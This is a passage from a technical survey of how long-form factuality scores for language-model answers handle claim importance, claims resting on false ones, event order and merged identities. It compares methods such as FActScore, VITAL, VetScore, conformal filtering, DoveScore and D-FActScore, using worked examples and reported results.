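### What the filter leaves in and takes out

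Core lowered the score by only 4.4 points on ordinary biographies, and removing duplicates in TriQua also had a small effect. This suggests that padding is a minor problem until developers reward a model for its score. The splitter also causes some of the overlap. In a blind rating for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, experts found overlapping claims in almost every list produced with FActScore's prompt.

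On medical questions, Core lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) object to filtering in such fields, arguing that uninformative claims are rare in veterinary answers and that a filter might discard a claim that matters.

Core also keeps many linked errors. In the biography of Mara Lind, none of the three false claims about the prize (its year, the reason for it and where she collected it) entails another, because each adds a detail the others lack. Core would keep all eight claims, and the score would stay at five out of eight.

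### The wrong number of planets

A surprising claim is not necessarily important. Core uses its weights only to choose claims, and every claim it keeps counts equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about how many planets the solar system has. One long answer says nine, while another correctly says eight but mixes up Earth and Venus in the order of the planets. Each contains one mistake, so their precision is about the same, although only the first gets the question wrong.

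The VITAL metrics add a step in which GPT-4o labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question, whether or not the claim is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. VITAL recall measures how many vital facts from a list drawn from source documents appear in the answer.

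To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. GPT-4o then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece made false. For example, one answer correctly called Geronimo an Apache leader, and the false version made him a Sioux. These are the results for the 3,000 questions with a single correct answer:

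| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

VITAL precision fell by 24 points when the key fact was false, while FActScore fell by 6. Most of this difference comes from the number of claims each score counts. The altered answers contained about 22 claims on average, of which fewer than five were vital, so one false vital claim lowers the score by about 4 points when all claims count and by about 22 when only vital claims do. For the same reason, a judge's mistake on a vital claim has a larger effect on VITAL precision. Neither precision score changed when a fact was missing, because only recall can detect omissions.

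The strict version caught nearly 90% of the false answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals were presumably already wrong, but without human verdicts nobody can tell how many. GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact to alter and labelled the claims, so the test partly measures how consistently GPT-4o judges which claims matter.

Importance labels can also make an error in linked claims count several times. One question asks who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". In the original answer, GPT-4o labelled two claims as vital, one for each songwriter. The altered answer names two other songwriters, and GPT-4o labelled four claims as vital: one for each songwriter, one that "the duo" wrote the song, and one that they wrote it for Whitney Houston. If the judge takes "the duo" to mean the wrong pair, one substitution produces four vital errors.

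The metrics helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies. When the key fact was false, VITAL precision fell by 7 points and FActScore by 5. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace.

### Where could the weights come from?

An evaluator can give minor claims less weight instead of ignoring them. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases a claim's weight on how many of three other models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) make the claim when answering the same question. The weight is 4 if all three make it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Weighted precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all the claims.

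Their example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gets their population wrong, and the other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one false claim out of four, and weighting is meant to penalise the second answer more. But the reference answers would rarely say that the Han are the largest minority, so that false claim has no obvious weight. The method works for true claims, but its definition doesn't specify how heavily to penalise false ones. It also uses what models usually mention as a guide to what readers need.

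VetScore weights each claim by how much harm could follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A model rates this harm from 1 to 5, and VetScore raises the rating to the power 2.426. Kartáč and colleagues chose this exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

These choices lead to very different scores. Suppose an answer has one central claim and nine minor ones, and each method gives the central claim its highest weight and the others its lowest:

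| Method | Central claim's weight relative to a minor one | Score if only the central claim is wrong | Score if only one minor claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| MAD-Fact | 2 to 1 | 82% | 91% |
| VetScore | About 50 to 1 | 15% | 98% |
| VITAL precision | Minor claims do not count | 0% | 100% |

### Do people agree on what matters?

One objection to weighting claims is that it adds a subjective judgement to a score that is supposed to measure truth. Wanner and colleagues largely concede this, writing that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from" and that choosing them would require evidence about what users prefer. One could reply that giving every claim equal weight is also a subjective judgement.

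Ning and colleagues defend their weights with human ratings. Two people rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings correlated at 0.70 with a weighted score that combines precision and recall. The reported p-value of 0.036 implies that the correlation was calculated from nine data points, one for each model tested. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. Ning and colleagues also don't report the correlation for an unweighted score, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped.

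VetScore has better evidence. Three veterinary experts or students rated each of 4,986 claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.62 on whether the cited source supported a claim, but only 0.46 on how harmful the claim could be. Kartáč and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a few pairs of raters, and used a statistical model to adjust for how each person used the scale. The best judge model's harm ratings correlated at 0.76 with the adjusted ratings.

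Even so, the weights made little difference to the percentage score. Kartáč and colleagues compared VetScore with the experts' harm-weighted scores for whole answers. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.77 with harm weights and 0.79 without them. For the total amount of unsupported harm in a passage, the weights raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. They therefore seem more useful for finding dangerous passages than for calculating an average.

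People may agree more easily when they only have to judge whether a claim answers the user's question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 1,913 claims from older models' answers to 85 Japanese questions. The annotators labelled 25% as main, 65% as supplementary and 9% as irrelevant. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the original importance label for 96% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with VetScore's alpha because it isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is more likely when most claims fall into one category.

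Among the claims that the evidence showed to be true or false, 22% of the main claims and 22% of the supplementary ones were false. Giving main claims more weight would therefore hardly have changed the overall error rate, though it could have changed the scores of individual answers.

Main claims also seem to be harder to check. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but its 67.0% on main claims was the lowest of the four best models. A score based mostly on main claims therefore depends on the verdicts that judges are most likely to get wrong. Niwa and colleagues report accuracy separately for each level of importance, which avoids choosing weights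 but still requires someone to label the claims.

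## How should a claim be scored when it rests on a false one?

Besides weighting claims, an evaluator has to decide how to score a claim whose parent is false. In the invented biography of Mara Lind, the claim that she won the Halden Prize (C3) is false, and three more claims rest on it: that she won it for work on catalysts (C4, false), that she collected it in Oslo (C5, false) and that it is a chemistry prize (C6, true). The remaining four claims are true.

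### Four rules for one biography

| Rule | What happens to C4, C5 and C6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each claim on its own | C4 and C5 are wrong, C6 is right | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Deny credit | All three stay in the count and earn nothing | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Drop | All three leave the count | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Carry the error forward | Each is right if it fits the false claim | Up to 7 of 8 (87.5%) |

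Judging each claim on its own measures how much of the answer is true. It gives C6 credit, even though C6 is of no use to a reader who asked about Lind.

Denying credit to claims that rest on a false one measures how much of the answer a reader could keep after learning that Lind never won the prize. This changes the score only when a dependent claim is true, because false claims earn nothing even when each claim is judged alone. Here, C6 accounts for the entire difference between the two scores.

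A score that leaves out the dependent claims measures how often the model is right when it asserts something new. The invented prize then counts as one mistake, however much the model writes about it.

The rules move further apart if the model keeps writing about the prize. Suppose it adds ten more claims, which are either true facts about the prize's history or false details about Lind's ceremony:

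| Rule | Ten true facts added | Ten false details added |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each claim on its own | 83% | 28% |
| Deny credit | 22% | 22% |
| Drop | 80% | 80% |
| Carry the error forward | Up to 94% | Up to 94% |

Denying credit to claims that rest on a false one penalizes a model for elaborating on a mistake, which is reasonable if the score should reflect how much text a reader has to discard. Dropping those claims from the score removes this penalty. If each claim is judged alone, a model can partly offset an invented claim by surrounding it with true background.

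Carrying the error forward comes from school exams. Suppose a pupil works out a speed as 12 metres per second when it should be 10, then multiplies by five seconds and gets 60 metres. The marker takes off a mark for the speed but gives full marks for the multiplication. This works because the wrong speed still determines what the next line should be, so the marker can check it by multiplying 12 by five. The pupil has also shown that they can multiply, which is a separate skill.

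A false claim rarely determines what the next claim should be. Nobody can look up what Lind's prize was for, because Lind won no prize, so a marker could only judge whether work on catalysts sounds plausible for a chemist. Crediting C4 would reward the model for inventing things consistently. The case for crediting C5 is slightly stronger, because if winners of the Halden Prize always collect it in Oslo, the claim shows some knowledge of the prize, though it is still false about Lind. The rule suits answers that calculate something from a fact, such as one that gives the wrong year of birth and then subtracts correctly to get an age.

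Denying credit and dropping the claim both give the wrong result when only part of the parent claim is false, such as the year in C3. An evaluator would have to separate the year from the prize before applying either rule.

### What FActScore's annotators did

Min and colleagues had to choose a rule for such claims in 2023, when people checked the biographies by hand. In one sentence, a model credited the performer Ylona Garcia with appearances in three television programmes, but Wikipedia supported only one of the appearances. The list of claims also included, for each programme, a separate claim that it is a television show. Annotators marked this claim "supported" for the programme in which Garcia appeared and "irrelevant" for the other two.

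Four of the sentence's eight claims are supported, two are unsupported and two are irrelevant. FActScore keeps irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they earn no credit and the sentence scores 50%. Dropping the two irrelevant claims would give 67%. Judging them on their own would give 75%, since both programmes are real television shows.

The annotators' instructions give the example of a sentence that wrongly calls *Always* the actor Brad Johnson's first film, then says who directed it and when it came out. Annotators had to mark the claims about the director and the year irrelevant, whether or not they were true. They also had to correct each false sentence. Johnson's first film was *Nam Angels*, so the corrected sentence names that film. If the answer later said that he had appeared in *Nam Angels*, annotators had to mark this true claim irrelevant because it repeated the correction.

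Another instruction comes close to carrying the error forward. Suppose an answer claims that someone won a Grammy and that he won a Grammy in 2013, when he actually won an Academy Award that year. Annotators had to reject the first claim but accept the second, on the grounds that the second adds only the year. The same instructions therefore gave credit for a false statement about a Grammy while denying it for a true statement about a film's director.

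The choice of rule affects the published scores. Min and colleagues report the share of claims with each label, so we can estimate each system's score without the irrelevant claims. The last column below shows our estimate, which is the supported share divided by the sum of the supported and unsupported shares.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Published FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims |
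|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The labels do not add up to 100% because the systems sometimes declined to answer.

PerplexityAI gains about 14 points, twice as much as either of the others, but this comparison is misleading because the irrelevant label also covered text that was off topic from the start. For example, a system asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes. About 25% of PerplexityAI's answers contained such sentences, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question. Dropping irrelevant claims therefore removes the penalty for writing about the wrong person, which no rule for dependent claims should do. The other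 two systems' gains of six or seven points come mostly from claims that rested on an earlier error.

The automatic version of FActScore has no irrelevant label because its judge can answer only "true" or "false", so in principle it judges each claim on its own. But Lind's Wikipedia page would probably not mention which field the Halden Prize covers, since she never won it. A judge that relies on that page would reject C6, which has the same effect as denying credit, while a judge that draws on its own knowledge would accept it. The scoring rule therefore depends on which source the judge uses, rather than on a deliberate choice.

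Removing irrelevant claims can also lower a score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods for making models more accurate, found that for methods that produce long answers, filtering claims for relevance cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second dataset. The removed claims must have been scored as true more often than the rest. FActScore's annotators had counted irrelevant claims as failures, so removing them raised the score, but removing them can lower it when an automatic scorer has been accepting them as true.

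### Benchmarks that deny credit

Denying credit is easier when the evaluator knows in advance which conclusions an answer should contain. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 research questions that each require a series of findings, 12.1 on average, before the final answer. One question starts from a photograph of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame to a spy plane, then to a flight museum. A system that mistakes the phone for a Samsung will also get the processor, the aircraft and the museum wrong.

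People checked which findings depend on which. Let *a*ⱼ be 1 if the answer states finding *j* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *D*ⱼ be the findings on which *j* directly depends. The credit for *j* is

$$s_j = a_j \prod_{k \in D_j} s_k$$

Each *s* on the right is zero if anything before it failed, so one missing finding removes the credit for everything that rests on it, directly or indirectly. Findings on a separate branch keep their credit.

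Denying credit to findings that rest on a false one can be very harsh. If an answer gets every finding right in a chain of twelve except the second, it scores 92% when each finding counts alone and 8% when credit depends on the earlier ones. The measured differences across 25 systems were much smaller, between 0.3 and 8.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 74.4% to 68.6%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 73.6% to 70.3% and took first place. With only 102 questions, that change in first place could easily be due to chance.

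Small differences suggest that systems seldom state a later finding correctly without the earlier ones. However, an answer that leaves out an obvious step loses credit for everything after that step, just as it would if it got the step wrong.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* proposes a discount in place of a complete denial. The judge gives each criterion in a rubric a probability of being met. If *p* is the probability for a dependent criterion and *q* the probability for its parent, the dependent criterion's adjusted probability is

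$$p \times \left[q + (1-q)\lambda\right]$$

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the parent determines whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose a judge gives C6 a probability of 0.9 and its parent C3 a probability of 0.3. With λ at 0, C6 contributes 0.27 of a claim. With λ at 0.6, it contributes 0.65.

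The paper compares three ways of combining the criteria into a reward for training small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average result on three benchmarks was 66.4 when the reward ignored links, 64.0 when it denied credit and 72.6 when it applied the discount. The pattern was almost the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Denying credit probably did worst because judges make mistakes, and wrongly rejecting one parent removes credit for everything below it. These results compare how well each reward trains a model, so they don't show which rule gives the most accurate score, though the same weakness would affect a score too.

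### Removing a claim along with what rests on it

Links also matter when repairing an answer by deleting its doubtful claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to do this with a chosen error rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim scores higher when more of these answers support it. The method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and rewrites the rest as text.

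To set the threshold, people label the claims in a sample of answers. Each answer has a lowest safe threshold, at and above which every remaining claim is true. Suppose there are 49 labelled answers and the evaluator wants 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. The method sorts the 49 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 40th. If a new question comes from the same source, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 50 positions among them. It will be no higher than the chosen one 40 times in 50, which is 80%. In general, with *n* labelled answers and an allowed error rate of α,

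$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. The guarantee holds on average over all questions, so biographies of obscure people could still fall well short of the target.

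The method treats a filtered answer as correct if every claim left in it is correct. It could therefore delete the claim that Lind won the Halden Prize and keep the claim about the prize's field. The problem is worse in a mathematical solution, because a later step may make no sense without the deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The filter deleted the second calculation but kept the step "Setting these equal".

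Their version requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The method then deletes claims whose risk exceeds a threshold, goes through the rest in order, and deletes any that depend on a deleted claim. It sets the threshold using labelled examples, as before. It can also adjust a claim's risk by averaging it with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

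On the mathematics problems, this produced coherent and correct solutions 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets under the stricter definition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete. Without this help, the model's error rate was 28%. At the strictest setting, the rate fell to 10% when the model completed solutions with their links intact, but only to 26% when it completed solutions from the original filter. At the loosest setting, the rates were 14% and 19%.

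Filtering to a strict target can leave very little text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied claim-by-claim filtering to systems that run several searches, each building on the last. They used two older small models and three sets of 60 questions. At a target of 95%, at least 95.8% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and empty answers counted as successes. In the worst case, about nine answers in ten were empty. The filter scored claims by how closely their wording resembled the retrieved documents, which is a crude measure of truth, so a better score would probably keep more claims.

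### New errors and inherited ones

An evaluator who wants to carry errors forward has to know which mistakes are new. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, such as a wrong sum, from accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in themselves but use an earlier result that is wrong.

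The method has three stages. First, a model lists the premises of each step, which are the earlier steps it depends on. The model then checks each step for miscalculations and checks whether it follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution. Finally, a program labels a step an accumulation error if it is otherwise valid but has a faulty premise.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows how often two judges labelled each kind of step correctly in solutions with a wrong final answer.

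| Judge | Kind of step | With the whole solution so far | With only the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Native error | 48% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Accumulation error | 13% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Native error | 61% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accumulation error | 12% | 58% |

Judges that saw the whole solution almost never recognised an inherited error. Much of the improvement probably comes from the program in the last stage, since the judge now only has to find the original mistake, not notice that a valid step rests on a bad one. It still missed many of these mistakes, and when it misses one, every step that inherits the mistake also looks correct. Both judges date from 2024, so the absolute figures are weak evidence about current models.

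An evaluator could use the labels to apply any of the four rules to the same solution. The evaluator would count accumulation errors as right to carry the error forward, count them as wrong to deny credit, or leave them out of the score to drop them.

### Can a model find the links?

In mathematics, a model can usually find the premises that a step rests on. Mukherjee and colleagues measured recall, the share of true premises that a model finds, and precision, the share of the premises it lists that are real. GPT-4o had a recall of 94% and a precision of 86% on the easier school problems, but these fell to 90% and 69% on competition problems. Recall matters more for checking a step, because a missing premise may make the step impossible to verify, while an unnecessary one only gives the judge more to read. Precision also matters for scoring, because a false link can take credit away from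 a sound claim. The correct links came from another model, o1-preview, but the researchers checked 71 of its premise labels by hand and disagreed with only four.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with graphs they had drawn themselves. GPT-4o's graphs needed an average of 1.8 changes to match, and all ten were good enough for the guarantee. Graphs from Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 10.7 changes, and only four of the ten were good enough. GPT-4o also struggled with longer solutions.

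When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for the FActScore biographies, the results were "nonsensical" and contained loops, in which a claim ends up depending on itself. They concluded that biographies have no built-in direction. That seems too strong, because FActScore's annotators found plenty of claims that depended on earlier ones. A better explanation may be that the graphs record which claims can be deduced from which, and this is the wrong relation for facts. For example, the claim that Lind collected her prize in Oslo depends on the claim that she won it, but can't be deduced from it. The deduction only works in the other direction. A model that mixes up the two relations could easily draw arrows both ways. Asking which claims would lose their point if a given claim were false might work better, but that is a guess.

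Links between claims are also hard to score because the list of claims can change from one scoring run to the next. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two runs on the same answer produced identical lists less than half the time, and a link is lost when either of its claims is missing from the list. Guo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the findings and their links before any system answers the question, which is possible only when the steps to the answer are already known.

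The effect of a missed link depends on the scoring rule. If a system overlooks that C4 rests on the false prize, dropping dependent claims gives Lind's biography 4 of 6 (67%) instead of 80%. Denying credit still gives 50%, because C4 is false anyway. Overlooking the link to C6, which is true, raises the score under both rules, to 83% with dropping and 62.5% with denying credit. A false link can lower the score under both rules. If the system wrongly decides that Lind's teaching at Lund depended on the prize, the score falls to 75% with dropping and 37.5% with denying credit. Judging each claim on its own requires no links, which helps to explain why most evaluations still do it.

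## What is missed when each claim is checked alone?

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true, because a list of separate claims leaves out how they fit together. Suppose the biography of Mara Lind added that she accused her professor of fraud and that she lost her post at Lund, and both claims are true. The dismissal looks like retaliation if the accusation comes first, while the accusation looks like revenge if it comes after the dismissal. A splitter can extract the same two claims from either version.

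FActScore then gives the versions the same score, because it adds up verdicts and a sum doesn't depend on order. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, since it would still receive the claims one at a time. FActScore also misses the error when an answer joins two true claims with a false "because", or when it presents facts about several people as facts about one.

### True events in the wrong order

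*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether scorers notice a false order of events. In one example, Mike's violence comes before a breakup and before Amy goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the cause of the violence and shifts the blame to Amy.

They started with 1,303 pairs of a source text and its summary, made up of 666 television series transcripts with recaps and 637 literary texts with summaries. The sources averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then turned the shuffled list back into a story, adding one event at a time, and was told that each new event happened after everything already written.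 When the model received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep to the new order.

Zheng and colleagues set each lie's difficulty by the share of all event pairs it reversed (ten events make 45 pairs). An "easy" lie reversed 80–90% of the pairs, a "medium" one 55–65%, a "hard" one 30–40% and an "extreme" one only 5–15%, so the extreme lies were closest to the truth. The model also retold the true summaries and the lies with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened.

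Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 lies and 200 retellings. Depending on the difficulty, 96–100% of the lies differed in meaning from the true summary, 98–100% kept its events, and 94–98% read smoothly. At least 98% of the retellings kept the meaning of the original.

The results are in AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two lies score 0.7 and 0.5. The true summary scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. A perfect scorer gets 100%, and random scoring averages 50%.

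| Method | What it checks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Single claims | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Single claims and their order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

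FActScore did no better than chance. The same model gained almost 14 points when it read the whole text. This was the best result among existing methods, but it was still weak, since the model gave the better score to the lie in more than a third of comparisons.

AlignScore beat chance, but its result hardly changed with the difficulty, so it was probably responding to something other than the order of events, perhaps to differences in style between human-written summaries and model-written lies. ROUGE, which only counts words and phrases shared with the source, also stayed flat, at about 54%. But the whole-text results fell as the lies came closer to the truth, as expected if the models were following the order of events.

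### Adding a check on order

DoveScore, the last row of the table, is Zheng and colleagues' own method. A model first splits the text into events, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptions that have no place in a sequence, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each claim against the source. It then arranges the supported events twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the answer gives, and a formula compares the two lists:

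$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here *S*_E is the share of events that the source supports, *S*_D is the same share for descriptions, and α is the share of claims that are events. The order score *S*_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

Suppose an answer contains six events and four descriptions, all true. Six events make 15 pairs. If five pairs are in the wrong order, *S*_O is 0.67 and DoveScore is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 80%. If only one pair is wrong, the score is 96%. FActScore gives 100% in both cases.

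DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points and AlignScore by 8.6, but GPT-4o mini reading the whole text by only one point. Most of the gain therefore comes from recovering information lost when the text is split into separate claims. At the extreme level, DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-text reading, probably because a single reversed pair lowers the score so little that a few mistaken verdicts on other claims can outweigh it. The formula also applies the same penalty to every reversed pair, whether the reversal shifts the blame for violence or swaps two unrelated errands.

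Another way to score order is to make it an item on the checklist. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this in GAMUT, a benchmark of everyday questions about photographs. If a good answer must describe a process, the checklist has one item for each required step and another for their order. An answer that gives four steps in the wrong order can then fail one item out of five. The evaluator has to know the right order in advance, but the judge only has to check whether the answer follows it.

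### Two people in one biography

Checking each claim alone can miss that the claims are about different people. In 2023, Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of one Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer, and the death year belongs to an American football coach with the same name. The biography still scored 100% because Wikipedia supports each date separately.

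Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share (4.6 on average). They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography.

Their remedy, D-FActScore, adds two steps between splitting and checking. It groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the one Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against that page only. If *A*ᵢ is a group of claims and *C*ᵢ is the matching page, the score is

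$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i \text{ supports } a\,]$$

An answer that clearly describes two different people loses no points, because its claims form two groups. If it merges them into one person, the claims form a single group, and every claim about the person on the wrong page fails. One biography of the explorer John Hemming also described the education of two other men of that name, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

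Chiang and Lee had people score 100 biographies from each of three models, then scored the same biographies automatically:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

In the human scores, Llama led Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore and trailed it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. The automatic scores put Tulu ahead on both measures, so they don't show this reversal, and they show only about half of Llama's loss.

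These models are old, and the test used easily confused names and passages, so the drops are weak evidence about ordinary biographies. The original FActScore had some protection against this error because it checked each biography against one person's page. A checker that searches the whole web for each claim is at greater risk, since it may find support for one claim on a page about one person and for the next on a page about someone else. A checker that also sees the full answer, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5, has a chance of detecting the mix-up.

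### A false "because"

Chiang and Lee mention false causal links but leave them for later work. Their example is the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so the sentence gets a full score if the splitter drops the "because".

A better splitter can fix this when the answer states the relation. For their Japanese dataset, Niwa and colleagues used a procedure that restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison to each claim. The judge then receives the claim that Tokyo's population is the result of Mount Fuji's height, and can reject it.

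A causal link is harder to check when the answer only implies it. The misleading story about Amy doesn't need to state that her outing led to the violence, because readers will infer it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of such methods, since a logically sound claim can still mislead when readers infer more than it states. The survey also found no criterion in the work it covers to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth. An evaluator who wants to catch implied causes has to decide what a typical reader would infer, and may penalise an answer for something it didn't state. A selection of true facts can also mislead if it leaves out caveats or conditions, as *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) points out.

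### Do newer judges notice?

The judges in MontageLie were small, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with stronger ones. The closest test from 2026 is ChronoFake, in *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* by Wang, Gao and colleagues. The paper begins with a real case, a narrative claiming that US congressman Adam Schiff described President Trump's call with the Ukrainian president before the White House released its memorandum of the call. Both events happened, but the memorandum came out a day before Schiff's account.

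ChronoFake contains 30,706 generated articles about real events. About a third put the events in a false order. The rest are true, but half of these use flashbacks, so a detector can't identify the false articles just by checking whether the events are told out of chronological order. Two systems that retrieve evidence classified 75% and 77% of the articles correctly, compared with about 68% for labeling every article true.

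Wang and colleagues' own system reached 89%. It uses GPT-5.4 mini to work out the article's timeline, retrieves dated evidence for each event, and checks the timeline against that evidence. For example, one article placed the opening of a post office in Ebor after its 1869 closure and 1910 reopening, but the office had opened in 1868. The system needs evidence about the right event, and a search may return a similar event from another period.

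Two results give reason to doubt that the 89% accuracy reflects an understanding of order. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 80% after training when given the articles without any evidence, so the false articles probably contain other clues. When Wang and colleagues trained their system only on ordinary fake news, its accuracy on ChronoFake fell to 70%, barely better than labeling every article true.

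Judges do better when asked directly about order. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people mark the errors in 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, then asked judges about one type of error at a time. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 78% on turns in the wrong order, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 70B both scored 73%. Wrong order was one of the easier errors to find. GPT-5 scored only 55% on changes of meaning, such as replacing mushrooms with tofu. FActScore therefore misses errors in order mainly because of what the judge is given, and less because judges can't follow a sequence.

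Some newer judges can also handle long texts, though not reliably. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether judges can find errors, including errors of time and cause, in summaries of long stretches of novels. Across four lengths, GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy of 74–81% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 79–83%. These figures combine eight types of error, so accuracy on time and cause alone could be different. All the judges in these tests are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

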